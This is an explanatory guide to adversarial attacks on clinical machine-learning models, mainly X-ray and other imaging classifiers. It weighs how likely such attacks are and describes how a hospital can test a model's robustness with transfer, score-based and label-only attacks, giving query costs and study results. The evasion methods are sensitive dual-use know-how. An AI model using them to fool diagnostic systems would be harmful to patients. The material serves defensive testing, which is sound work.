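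The amount of research on an attack is also a poor guide to how likely it is. Of the healthcare studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% concerned adversarial examples for evasion and 8.2% concerned availability attacks, which make a model unusable. They also found about twenty times as much work on image diagnosis as on disease risk prediction. Much of this pattern is probably due to public image datasets being easy to get and gradient attacks working well on them. A hospital that set its priorities by these numbers would focus mostly on imaging and put very little effort into protecting the deterioration score used on its wards.

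### The claim that attackers lack the weights

The usual argument that white-box tests overstate risk has three premises: real attackers don't have the weights, attacks without the weights mostly fail, and people who want to do harm have easier ways to do it. Each premise can hold for some clinical products and not others. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* makes a version of this argument for network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't inspect and weren't meant to query.

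The premise that attackers lack a model's weights is most convincing for a private model that runs on the supplier's own servers. It is false for a hospital that deploys an openly released model unchanged, because anyone can download the same weights. BiomedCLIP is openly released, and the two chest X-ray networks that Hirano and colleagues attacked were also open-source.

Many private models are partly exposed because their developers started from a public base model, as Gabriel and Yusuf did. An outsider would lack the final weights but could guess the architecture and download the base model. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris accept that this makes grey-box attacks on imaging models more reasonable than white-box ones, although they are mostly sceptical about the danger.

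Software that runs on a phone or scanner stores the model's weights on a device that other people control. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found that 41% of mobile apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. That figure covers apps in general, so a hospital would have to ask about its own. The antivirus company Cylance had a similar problem because it sold its product to home users. Researchers worked out the product's list of trusted files and copied strings from it into malicious files, which the detector then classified as harmless.

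Attackers can also copy a model, find inputs that fool the copy and use them against the original. This is called a transfer attack, and it needs only a copy that makes similar mistakes. Researchers did this to a spam filter from the company Proofpoint. They trained their copy on information about the filter's decisions that it left in the emails it processed, then used the copy to work out how to evade the original. Raff and colleagues consider the damage limited because other parts of the filtering system still worked. They also doubt that copying a model is worth the trouble, since a thief could usually build a competing product more easily, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who wants the copy only for a transfer attack.

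Weights can also leak through ordinary security failures. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition company that exposed its training data and code through a badly configured web service. They call robust models a secondary line of defence in such cases, since an attacker has to break in first.

A hospital can check much of this by asking its supplier which base model the developers used, whether anyone has published the final weights, whether the software runs outside the supplier's servers, who at the supplier can read the model file, and whether the service returns probabilities or only labels.

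Even if the answers are reassuring, the hospital shouldn't rely on the weights staying secret. Security engineers generally hold that a design should remain safe when an attacker knows how it works, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that researchers apply the same principle to machine learning. The principle matters here because one leaked file can expose every hospital that uses the model, nobody may notice the leak, and the supplier can't make the old weights secret again. Secrecy does make attacks harder, so the threat model should include it, along with an estimate of what would happen if it failed. A white-box test helps with that estimate.

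### The claim that attacks without the weights mostly fail

Success rates for attackers without the weights vary so much that this premise needs testing on the model in question. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. A 33% success rate would be reassuring for some products, but not for a clinic where a patient could submit several photographs and needed only one of them to work.

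An attacker who can see scores can also attack without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever change helps most, and repeats. This follows the same strategy as the paper's gradient attack, but it takes more attempts because the gradient shows which positions in the file are worth changing.

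Expertise can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors while keeping the pages looking the same. Entrants couldn't see inside the detectors but received a probability for each page they submitted. Four teams beat all seven detectors with all ten pages, and the winners needed only 320 queries.

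Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky won the contest. They had planned to copy the detectors and attack the copies, which takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw how few the leaders had used. Instead, they relied on their knowledge of web pages, and they made their last submission on day 42. Another entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably by automating them with little human work. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the total effort an attack takes. The contest also suited experts because there are many ways to change a web page's code without changing how the page looks. There may be fewer ways to do this with an X-ray.

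Grosse and colleagues conclude that research on black-box evasion often assumes more queries than real systems allow. They also say that some attacks need few queries, so they don't treat limited access as a reason to ignore the problem.

The clearest clinical example of how an attacker's access changes a result comes from membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This could reveal that the person had a certain illness. Chang and colleagues tested the attack on a 13-layer network that classifies heart rhythms from electrocardiograms (ECGs), using a public set of 8,528 recordings.

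Their stronger attacker had similar data and trained 16 shadow models, which are stand-ins that show how such a network responds to records it has and hasn't seen. Their weaker attacker saw only the network's outputs and already knew some of the training records. The researchers varied how many:

| Attacker | Balanced accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 shadow models | 61.3% | 2.1% |
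| Outputs and 50% of training records | 58.2% | 6.2% |
| Outputs and 30% | 55.8% | 4.7% |
| Outputs and 10% | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| Outputs and 5% | 54.6% | 2.0% |
| Outputs and 1% | 53.5% | 0.2% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 0.1% |

Balanced accuracy averages the attacker's accuracy on members and non-members. The last column gives the share of members the attacker identifies while wrongly labelling one non-member in a thousand as a member. The network trained on half of the recordings, so 1% of its training set is about 43 records. An attacker who knows only that many records performs close to guessing. Chang and colleagues say that controlling many training records would be hard in practice, and conclude that current attacks of this kind may not pose a severe privacy risk to ECG models.

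Their table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. They varied the number of known records for only one attack method. Two simpler methods reached a balanced accuracy of 59.9% with 10% of the records, almost as high as the stronger attacker's, although they did no better than guessing in the last column. An attacker who knew half the records found more members than the one with shadow models. The result depends on the method and the measure as well as the attacker's access, and the same is likely true of evasion.

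### The claim that attackers choose cheaper methods

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for evidence of what real attackers do. The database then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures, and they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector and found the 100 likely adversarial examples that NIST describes. Attackers had changed the style of the impersonated company's name in 25 of them, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped the image in 20. Some had left out the logo or the name.

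The sample came from 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain during July 2022, so it would have excluded any phishing page that a gradient attack had caused the detector to classify confidently as safe. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is uncertain, because a finished image rarely shows how someone made it. They say that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. When they presented the paper in February 2023, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their slides about whether real attackers compute gradients.

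Raff and colleagues point out that altering a scan undetected takes far more effort than altering the patient's record to show the same finding. A clinician who wants to be paid for treatment that never happened can submit a false bill without attacking a model. Chang and colleagues mention a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. They describe no attack on a model in that case.

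Vendor insiders also have easier methods than computing an adversarial image. Someone who controls the service that runs a model could change its answers directly. The insider in the BiomedCLIP experiment would need a reason to use the image instead. Perhaps the hospital keeps the original output or checks the model file for changes.

If attackers choose easier methods, a low robust accuracy for the pneumonia service may overstate the danger of a gradient attack. It also does not measure the risk that a clinician submits another patient's X-ray or that an intruder replaces the image inside the hospital's archive. The hospital could spend a lot on a model that resists small pixel changes and remain vulnerable to both.

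Attackers have easier methods today, but Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option left as companies improve their ordinary security. They recommend that companies put robustness in their long-term plans even if they don't need it now.

### Separating incidents from demonstrations

Papers often call an attack "real-world" when researchers carried it out on a real product. Such a demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but an actual incident also shows that somebody wanted to carry it out and thought it worthwhile. Raff and colleagues applied this distinction to eight well-known cases. Three were academic experiments, two were weaknesses that outsiders found and reported, and one was the exposed facial recognition data. Another was Google's disputed claim that Microsoft had copied its search results.

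That leaves one clear malicious success, a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check, then issued false invoices worth $77 million. As far as the account shows, they did this without computing a gradient against the recognition system. None of the eight cases involved a clinical model.

The medical incidents in these sources involve malware rather than adversarial attacks on machine learning. Chang and colleagues mention an Illinois hospital whose finances suffered seriously when malware prevented it from submitting insurance claims. Raff and colleagues say that health institutions do not yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks, and that criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware. The reason they give is that an adversarial attack currently takes a lot of effort for little benefit.

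Demonstrations of attacks on clinical models are much easier to find, and the one on BiomedCLIP is typical. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that private datasets and ethical limits keep most of this research in controlled settings, where it may not capture the risks in a working hospital.

A low count of incidents is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack on a clinical model would look like an ordinary wrong answer and hospitals may have no reason to investigate it. The database search is also four years old, and many more hospitals may now use AI. Anyone writing a threat model should repeat the search for the current year, using the product's name and plain terms such as "altered image" and "falsified" as well as "adversarial". For each incident found, they should record who caused it, whether that person meant harm, what access that person had and whether the output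 affected a patient.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Developers can train a model to resist attacks, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary patients, and Raff and colleagues say it can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. They offer a simple model of the trade-off. Risk is the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and the formula assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. A robust model makes errors on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. Leaving aside the cost of training, their equation rearranges to give the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

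z = r·p·A / (1 − p + r·p)

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- r is the cost of an error caused by an attack, divided by the cost of an ordinary error.
- z is the break-even loss of accuracy.

With A = 95%, the formula gives these values:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |
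| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 points | 0.095 points | 0.94 points |

The top-left entry is Raff and colleagues' example, in which the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If attacks are a hundred times rarer and each does no more harm than an ordinary error, the hospital should accept almost no loss of accuracy. A robust model that misdiagnosed one more patient in a hundred would then do far more harm than it prevented.

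The formula doesn't use the measured white-box result, since it already assumes that attacks succeed. The answer depends on p and r, which white-box papers rarely estimate. Raff and colleagues set p close to zero for white-box evasion, low for black-box and medium for grey-box, and say that these values come from their own judgement. A hospital would need to defend its own values, and would naturally start from the rows of its threat model.

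Audits can put an upper limit on p. If independent experts check 300 randomly chosen predictions and find no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that successful attacks make up no more than about 1% of predictions. Showing that they make up less than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checks without an error. Models make ordinary mistakes too, so the experts would have to tell these apart from attacks or count every mistake as a possible attack, which would make the limit much looser.

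Raff and colleagues recommend other measures that don't involve retraining for robustness, such as requiring users to identify themselves and adding rules outside the model. Regular retraining can also make an attack stop working, though this may help less in hospitals, where a model's weights usually stay fixed between supplier updates.

They do see a need for robust models where attackers are well funded or the rewards are high, with governments and banks as the main examples. They see the same need for companies whose successful models are built into many customers' products, and for software that a motivated attacker can take apart. A supplier whose X-ray model runs in hundreds of hospitals fits this description better than any one of those hospitals, so the supplier may be the right party to pay for robustness.

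### What AI agents change about cost

The skill required used to be a large part of what made an attack difficult, and AI agents may have made some of that skill very easy to obtain. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, published in July 2026, Eniolade asked three language models to audit the security of clinical prediction models. Each agent could run commands on a computer and had to write its own code from pseudocode. The audit included an FGSM attack, a membership inference attack and a test of how far patients' records lay from the model's decision boundary. Eniolade counts a fourth attack, but it measures calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes.

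The agents worked on six models, three that diagnose breast cancer and three that predict deaths in intensive care. Each agent had three runs per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, which was then already more than a year old, each completed all 18 runs, and the older GPT-4o completed 11. The 18 runs cost about $12 with Claude (67 cents per run) and $8 with GPT-4.1 (44 cents per run). Completing all 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%, using the Wilson interval, and that range may be too narrow because the runs were repeated on the same six models.

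Eniolade gave these agents the trained model, the patient data and step-by-step instructions for each attack. The models were simple, with at most 30 inputs, and he says the task would need changes to cover deep networks. The study shows that an agent can turn written instructions into a working attack for less than a dollar. It leaves open whether an agent could choose the right attack, obtain the weights or get an altered record into a hospital's system.

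Coding the attack may never have been the main obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part was engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious features in common. Agents may reduce that cost too, but Eniolade didn't test whether they do.

Agents that supply technical skill make the most difference for attackers who already have access. A stranger with an agent still has no model weights and no way to submit an image. A vendor's support engineer who can copy the model file but has never written a gradient attack is now in a much better position to try one. A clinician who can query the model and read patient records is also in a much better position to attack it, since the boundary test in Eniolade's audit used only the model's outputs and other patients' data. Revisions to the threat model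 should therefore start by lowering the estimated difficulty of attacks by insiders.

Defenders can run the same attacks just as quickly. According to Eniolade, Claude audited all six models in about 25 minutes. He says a manual audit would take weeks, although he didn't time one. A hospital that has the model file and suitable patient data could run a similar audit before deployment. Many hospitals buy their models as a cloud service and never receive the file, so they would have to either ask the supplier to run the audit or test the service themselves through its outputs.

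## Running a black-box test of an imaging model

A hospital that buys its X-ray model as a cloud service can still test how well the model resists attack, because three kinds of attack work without access to the weights. A transfer attack is computed on a surrogate model and then tried on the target. A score-based attack sends the target many slightly different images and uses the returned probabilities to decide what to change next. A label-only attack also works by trial and error but uses only the model's final answer. Label-only attacks are also commonly called "decision-based", the term used in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences.

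| Attack | Access needed | Typical queries per image | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A surrogate and similar images | One, to submit the result | The attacker can't retry, or the target's base model is public |
| Score-based | A probability or other score for each input | Hundreds to thousands | The product shows scores and accepts repeated submissions |
| Label-only | The final answer for each input | Often thousands | The product shows only a flag or a diagnosis |

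A tester should run every attack that is possible with the access the product allows. Almost every test should include the transfer attack because it requires so little access to the target model.

### Transfer from a surrogate

The tester first trains a surrogate for the same task, for example by fine-tuning a public base model on public chest X-rays. The tester then uses FGSM or PGD on the surrogate to alter an image within the perturbation budget, and checks that the altered image fools the surrogate. Finally, the tester submits that image to the target model to see whether it also fools the target.

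Transfer works because different networks often make similar mistakes. A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2021) cites earlier evidence that the boundaries of two networks usually lie closer to each other than to the images. A change that pushes an image across one boundary therefore often pushes it across the other.

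A tester should try both FGSM and PGD, because the attack that works best on the surrogate may not transfer best. In one of Bortsova and colleagues' tests, on photographs of the retina, FGSM did more damage to the target than PGD with the same budget. PGD's many small steps may fit details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, distinguishes transfer between architectures, between training datasets and between tasks. An outsider attacking a hospital's model would probably develop the attack on a substitute model with a different architecture and different training data, so a realistic test should vary both.

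### Searching with scores

Let f(x) be the target model's score for the correct answer on image x minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The model is wrong when f(x) is negative. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it finds an image within the perturbation budget that makes f negative, using at most n queries.

An attacker with white-box access would compute the gradient of f and follow it downhill. Someone who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing one input at a time:

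slope for input i ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ means "change input i only". Each slope takes two queries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, or about 209 days at one query a minute. Ten steps of PGD would take nearly six years. Changing the three colour channels of a grey X-ray together cuts the time for one gradient to about 70 days, which is still impractical.

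Score-based attacks avoid most of this cost by estimating the slope along a few random directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual formula:

estimated gradient = (1/m) Σ [ ( f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x) ) / μ ] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a random pattern covering the whole image, μ is a small step size, and m is the number of patterns. With 50 patterns, each step takes 51 queries, so 20 steps take 1,020 queries, or 17 hours at one query a minute.

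The estimate is crude because the 50 patterns, if they are at right angles to one another, typically capture only about √(50/150,528), or 2%, of the gradient's length. An attacker can improve it by changing blocks of pixels together, although this rules out any pattern finer than a block. Dividing a grey image into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels leaves only 196 values to estimate, and 50 patterns then capture about half the length of the gradient for those blocks. Even testing every block separately takes only 392 queries, or six and a half hours.

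Random search works without estimating a gradient. The attacker changes part of the image, checks the score, and keeps the change only if f falls. Square Attack, a well-known version, changes one square region at a time. If a pneumonia score drops from 0.81 to 0.78 after one square gets lighter, the attacker keeps that change and tries another square.

Javeri and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on ResNet-50, a standard image network, using everyday photographs and at most 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of images and took an average of 134 queries per success. Bandit, which estimates gradients using information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels, succeeded on 87.1% and took an average of 252. At one query a minute, 134 queries would take a little over two hours.

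Those attacks could change each pixel by 5% of the full range, or about 13 grey levels. If attacks on an X-ray model can change each pixel by only 2 or 3 grey levels, they may need many more queries or fail more often. Medical research gives little guidance on this, because most of the studies that *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists by access level assume white-box access.

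### Searching with labels only

A label-only attacker can't tell whether a small change has brought the model closer to an error, so the attacker usually starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to label an X-ray showing pneumonia as "normal". They could start by blending it equally with another patient's normal X-ray. If the model labels the blend normal, they try one with more of the pneumonia image, and if it labels the blend pneumonia, they try one with less. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

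The blend still looks nothing like a slightly altered X-ray, so the attacker adds small random patterns to it, notes which give "normal" and which give "pneumonia", and averages the results to estimate which direction leads most directly into the "normal" side. They step further in that direction, blend back towards the original and repeat. Each round should bring the image closer to the original while the model still answers "normal", and the attack succeeds once the change to every pixel is within the budget. HopSkipJump is a published method of this kind.

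Each query shows only which side of the boundary an image is on, so these attacks often need more queries than score-based ones. They are still worth running on a product that shows scores, because some defences change only the scores. The defence that Javeri and colleagues propose alters the returned probabilities but always keeps the top label, so a label-only attacker would get the same answers with or without it.

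### What limits, logs and rounding do

A rate limit slows an attack that needs many queries. At one query a minute, 1,000 queries take about 17 hours. If a clinician can submit only 20 images a day, the same 1,000 queries take 50 days. The supplier may change the model during that time, and the attacker would then have to start again. A rate limit barely slows a transfer attack, which needs a single submission.

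Logging also works best against attacks that need many queries. A search on one X-ray leaves hundreds of nearly identical images in the log, which a simple comparison of recent submissions could detect. The log helps only if somebody checks it or the software raises an alarm, so testers should also find out whether anyone noticed the attack.

Rounded scores hide small improvements from an attacker. If changing one pixel moves a probability by 0.0001, a service that reports whole percentages will usually return the same number. Changing a block of 256 pixels might move it by 0.02, which would usually show. Rounding therefore pushes attackers towards larger changes, and with extreme rounding the score gives them no more information than a label. A tester should use the scores a customer would see, because an internal test account that reports eight decimal places would make the attack look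 easier than it is.

### What the early medical tests found

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested three medical image classifiers in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), one each for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. Each was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on public medical images. One attack used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, and the other placed a conspicuous patch over part of the image. For the black-box tests, they computed each attack on a separately trained model with the same architecture.

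| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, from a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, from a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Finlayson and colleagues called both the white-box and black-box attacks highly successful, and these numbers support that. The control in the last row shows that just covering part of the image did far less damage than the designed patch. On skin images, the patch made with a surrogate model also worked much better than small pixel changes, though anyone looking at the image would see the patch.

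However, these surrogates shared an architecture and a pre-trained base with their targets, and Bortsova and colleagues say that the study also assumed the same training data. An attacker with that information has grey-box access, so the results don't show what an outsider could do.

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much each of these similarities matters. They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, some containing cancer. They randomly divided the training patients into two halves so they could train a surrogate on the same half as the target or on the other half. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet121, with and without ImageNet pre-training, and attacked the models with FGSM and PGD. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale of −1 to 1, or about 2.6 grey levels.

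They report AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the model ranks every such pair the wrong way round. Each figure below is an average over both attacks and both architectures.

| Target, and what the surrogate shared with it | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
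| Architecture, pre-training and data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-training and data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pre-training, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Architecture and data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Data only | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Architecture only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| None of these | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Shared pre-training made the attacks on the retinal and X-ray models far more effective, even when the target and surrogate had different architectures. When the target was pre-trained and a surrogate of the same architecture was not, the retinal target kept an AUC of 0.80. An attack's success can therefore depend heavily on the attacker's best guess about the base model. On lymph-node patches, shared pre-training made the attack less effective. Pre-training hadn't improved accuracy on that task, and Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks keep more of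 what they learned from ImageNet when it is useful for the new task.

Different training data weakened the attack in every comparison, though only slightly for X-rays when the architecture also differed. Even in the last row, both models' training data came from the same collection, with the same sources and labels. An attacker with another hospital's images would probably do worse.

Transfer attacks barely affected targets trained on only a tenth as many images without pre-training. On retinal photographs, the AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60. But a model with an AUC of 0.61 is poor at detecting eye disease, so its resistance is of little value. The pre-trained version's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate shared its architecture and pre-training.

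Based on these results, Bortsova and colleagues recommended using private training data and less common architectures and publishing less about a model's design, alongside other defences. They acknowledged that avoiding pre-training can reduce accuracy. They also found that black-box changes became visible before they were highly effective, and concluded that medical imaging systems may not be very easy to attack without the weights.

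### Results from 2025 and 2026

Curl and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, with seven networks, seven attacks and five budgets on four medical datasets. Averaged over all tests, each attack computed on a single surrogate had a success rate of 80.5–81.4%, while an attack that combined several surrogates reached 92.3%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that an attacker has little need for the target model's weights.

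There are two reasons to doubt these black-box rates. One is that, like the white-box rates from the same study, they probably include many mistakes that the networks, which had no medical training, were already making. A network guessing at random among the seven types of skin lesion in one dataset would be wrong about 86% of the time with no attack. Average black-box success on the convolutional networks, the older of the two families tested, stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the budget rose from 2 to 32 grey levels. If the attack were causing most of the errors, this sixteenfold increase should have raised the success rate much more.

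The other reason is that the 92.3% seems to come from an attack that used the target's own gradients, which would make it white-box. The paper describes the combined attack as using gradients from all the surrogates in a family of networks, and the targets came from the same family. Access to the target's gradients would explain why the attack's white-box rate was only 1.1 points higher.

Other researchers are designing attacks specifically for medical images. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to outline the lesion in a skin or retinal image and another to generate changes inside the outline. The researchers train the generator to preserve the image's texture while disrupting the features that a surrogate relies on most, in the hope that other models rely on them too. They report better transfer than earlier methods. Limiting changes to the lesion may make them harder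 to notice, but the lesion is also where a dermatologist is most likely to look.

For medical foundation models, *When Background Matters* (2026) tested transfer attacks on systems that give written answers to questions about an image. The targets included open medical models and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Written answers can't simply be marked right or wrong, so three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared each model's answers before and after the attack. They reviewed 30 cases for each type of image. Anyone testing a report-writing model will need a similar review, because rewording a report may leave its meaning unchanged, while omitting one "no" reverses it.

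GPT-5 and Gemini are general-purpose products, so results on them are not evidence about software that a regulator has cleared for diagnosis. Finlayson, Bortsova, Curl and Li, with their colleagues, all attacked research models. A hospital that needs evidence about a cleared product should ask the supplier for its test results or get permission to run a test. Bortsova and colleagues discuss private tests by the developer or another organisation, and suggest concentrating on the most likely attackers and keeping the attack details confidential.

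Another kind of change uses an image generator to redraw the whole X-ray with slight differences, instead of altering each pixel within a fixed limit. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* used a diffusion model, which creates a picture by gradually removing noise, and adjusted the text instructions guiding it until the redrawn X-ray fooled a classifier. In a test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.39 for DenseNet, from 0.76 to 0.56 for ResNet and from 0.68 to 0.40 for EfficientNet. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in that test and 73.8% in another covering many diseases. About a quarter of the images in the second test may therefore have shown a real change in the apparent diagnosis, and a classifier that changed its answer on those was not necessarily wrong.

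This attack is white-box because it follows the classifier's gradients, and the paper leaves transfer and query-based versions to future work. The paper also gives no results for X-rays that the diffusion model redrew without trying to fool the classifier, so the redrawing itself may have caused some of the fall. *CoRPA* (2025) describes a black-box alternative that changes clinical concepts from an X-ray's written report and has an image generator draw a matching picture. This method needs a report for each image, which an outsider may not have.

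### A paired test of access

Comparing a white-box result from one paper with a black-box result from another is a poor way to measure how much access to the model helps an attacker, because the models, images and attack budgets usually differ. A paired test keeps these the same and changes only what the attacker can see. The tester needs the model's weights for the white-box part, so for a cloud product the supplier would have to run that part.

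The tester chooses a fixed set of images that the model classifies correctly and reports the model's accuracy on the full, unaltered test set. Every attack uses those images, the same limit on changes in grey levels, and the same definition of success, either any wrong answer or a particular one. Every altered image also has to be saved in the file format that the product accepts, because an 8-bit file can't store a change of half a grey level.

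The white-box attack should be a strong suite such as AutoAttack. For grey-box access, the tester trains a surrogate from the same base model on different patients, then adds surrogates with different architectures or pre-training, as Bortsova and colleagues did. For score-only access, the tester uses both random search and gradient estimation, and for label-only access, a boundary search. Randomized attacks need several runs with different seeds.

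The tester then plots the share of images on which the attack succeeded against the number of queries used. The invented results below are for 200 images and a budget of 4 grey levels.

| Access | 1 query | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Grey-box, same base model | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Score-only | 0% | 9% | 61% | 88% |
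| Label-only | 0% | 0% | 12% | 47% |

The success rates in the white-box and grey-box rows stay constant because those attackers work offline and submit one finished image. If the product shows only labels and blocks users after 100 queries, the label-only attack fails. But an attacker who guesses the base model still fools the product on 38% of images at the first attempt, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the query limit alone. An attacker who has a surrogate and access to scores could try a transfer attack first, then search on the images where it failed.

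The query count has to cover everything sent to the target, including restarts, rejected changes and images used to find a starting point. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that one step of an attack may take several queries, so counting steps can understate the total. *STROKE* (2026), which tests an attack that covers small parts of an image, reports its comparisons carefully. One comparison uses the same images, hardware and query-counting method for each attack. Another takes rival results from an earlier paper, and *STROKE* labels it as not fully matched.

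A noise control is easy to add. Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the positions of each attack's pixel changes, which kept their sizes but destroyed their pattern. At their chosen budget, the shuffled changes reduced AUC on the retinal images only from 0.86 to 0.85, so the attacks' damage came from the pattern. At three times that budget, shuffled FGSM changes reduced AUC to 0.73, so a tester would have to account for the effect of noise before attributing the damage to the attack.

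### How a black-box test can mislead

A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. A tester with white-box access can at least inspect the gradient, but a failed black-box search may only mean that the step size was wrong or the query limit too low. The tester should first run the same code on a public model and check that it roughly matches published results. Raising the perturbation budget to half the pixel range should also make almost every attack succeed. If the success rate is still rising at the query limit, the result depends on that limit, and the tester should state this in the report.

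Defences can also weaken an attack that doesn't account for them. Javeri and colleagues tested an earlier defence, AAA, which alters a model's scores to mislead the attacker. On one ImageNet network, standard Square Attack fooled the defended model on 26.7% of images, while a version adapted to such defences fooled it on 40.5%.

A surrogate trained on the target's own data makes transfer look easier than it would be for an outsider. In Bortsova and colleagues' retinal test without pre-training, the target's AUC under attack was 0.44 with a surrogate of the same architecture trained on the same images. The AUC was 0.56 when the surrogate was trained on the other half of the patients, and 0.75 when it was trained on only half of those patients. A tester can avoid this problem by dividing the data by patient and checking that no target image appears in the surrogate's training set. But if a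 commercial model was trained on a well-known public dataset, an attacker may have the same data, and the test should include that case.

Average query counts are misleading when they include only successful attacks. Javeri and colleagues report these results for Square Attack on ResNet-18, a small network that classifies everyday pictures, with and without their own defence:

| | No defence | With the defence |
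|---|---|---|
| Success within 1,000 queries | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| Average queries per successful attack | 112 | 11 |
| Average with each failure counted as 1,000 | 118 | 696 |

The defence stopped most attacks. The second row makes attacks look ten times easier with the defence because the ones that still worked were on images that needed hardly any effort. The last row, calculated from the first two, is fairer, but it still understates the average effort because the failed attacks would have needed more than 1,000 queries. A plot of success against queries avoids this problem.

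### What the gap shows

The gap between white-box and black-box success rates measures how much less often these attacks succeed without white-box access, on this model and with this budget and number of queries. In the invented table, score-only attackers with 1,000 queries fooled the model on 61% of images, compared with 97% for white-box attackers. That 36-point difference is real protection against an attacker limited to 1,000 queries and the methods tested.

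Those images are still vulnerable, because the white-box attack found harmful changes within the budget that the black-box attack missed. With 10,000 queries, the gap in the table shrinks to 9 points. If a black-box attack fools the model on an image where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack missed a harmful change. The tester should then count that image as a white-box success too, since anyone with the weights could also run the black-box attack.

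Better attack methods can close the gap without any more access. In Javeri and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, Bandit (2019) had a success rate of 87.1% and Square Attack (2020) reached 99.5% with the same query limit. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compared two attacks on 100 non-medical samples, with eight queries per step for each. A standard score-based attack inside a diffusion process succeeded in 10% of runs, while a newer attack that searched for better instructions to the diffusion model succeeded in 49%. The setup favoured the newer attack because each diffusion step tended to undo the standard attack's changes. Even so, the result suggests that someone could adapt the white-box chest X-ray attack to work from scores alone.

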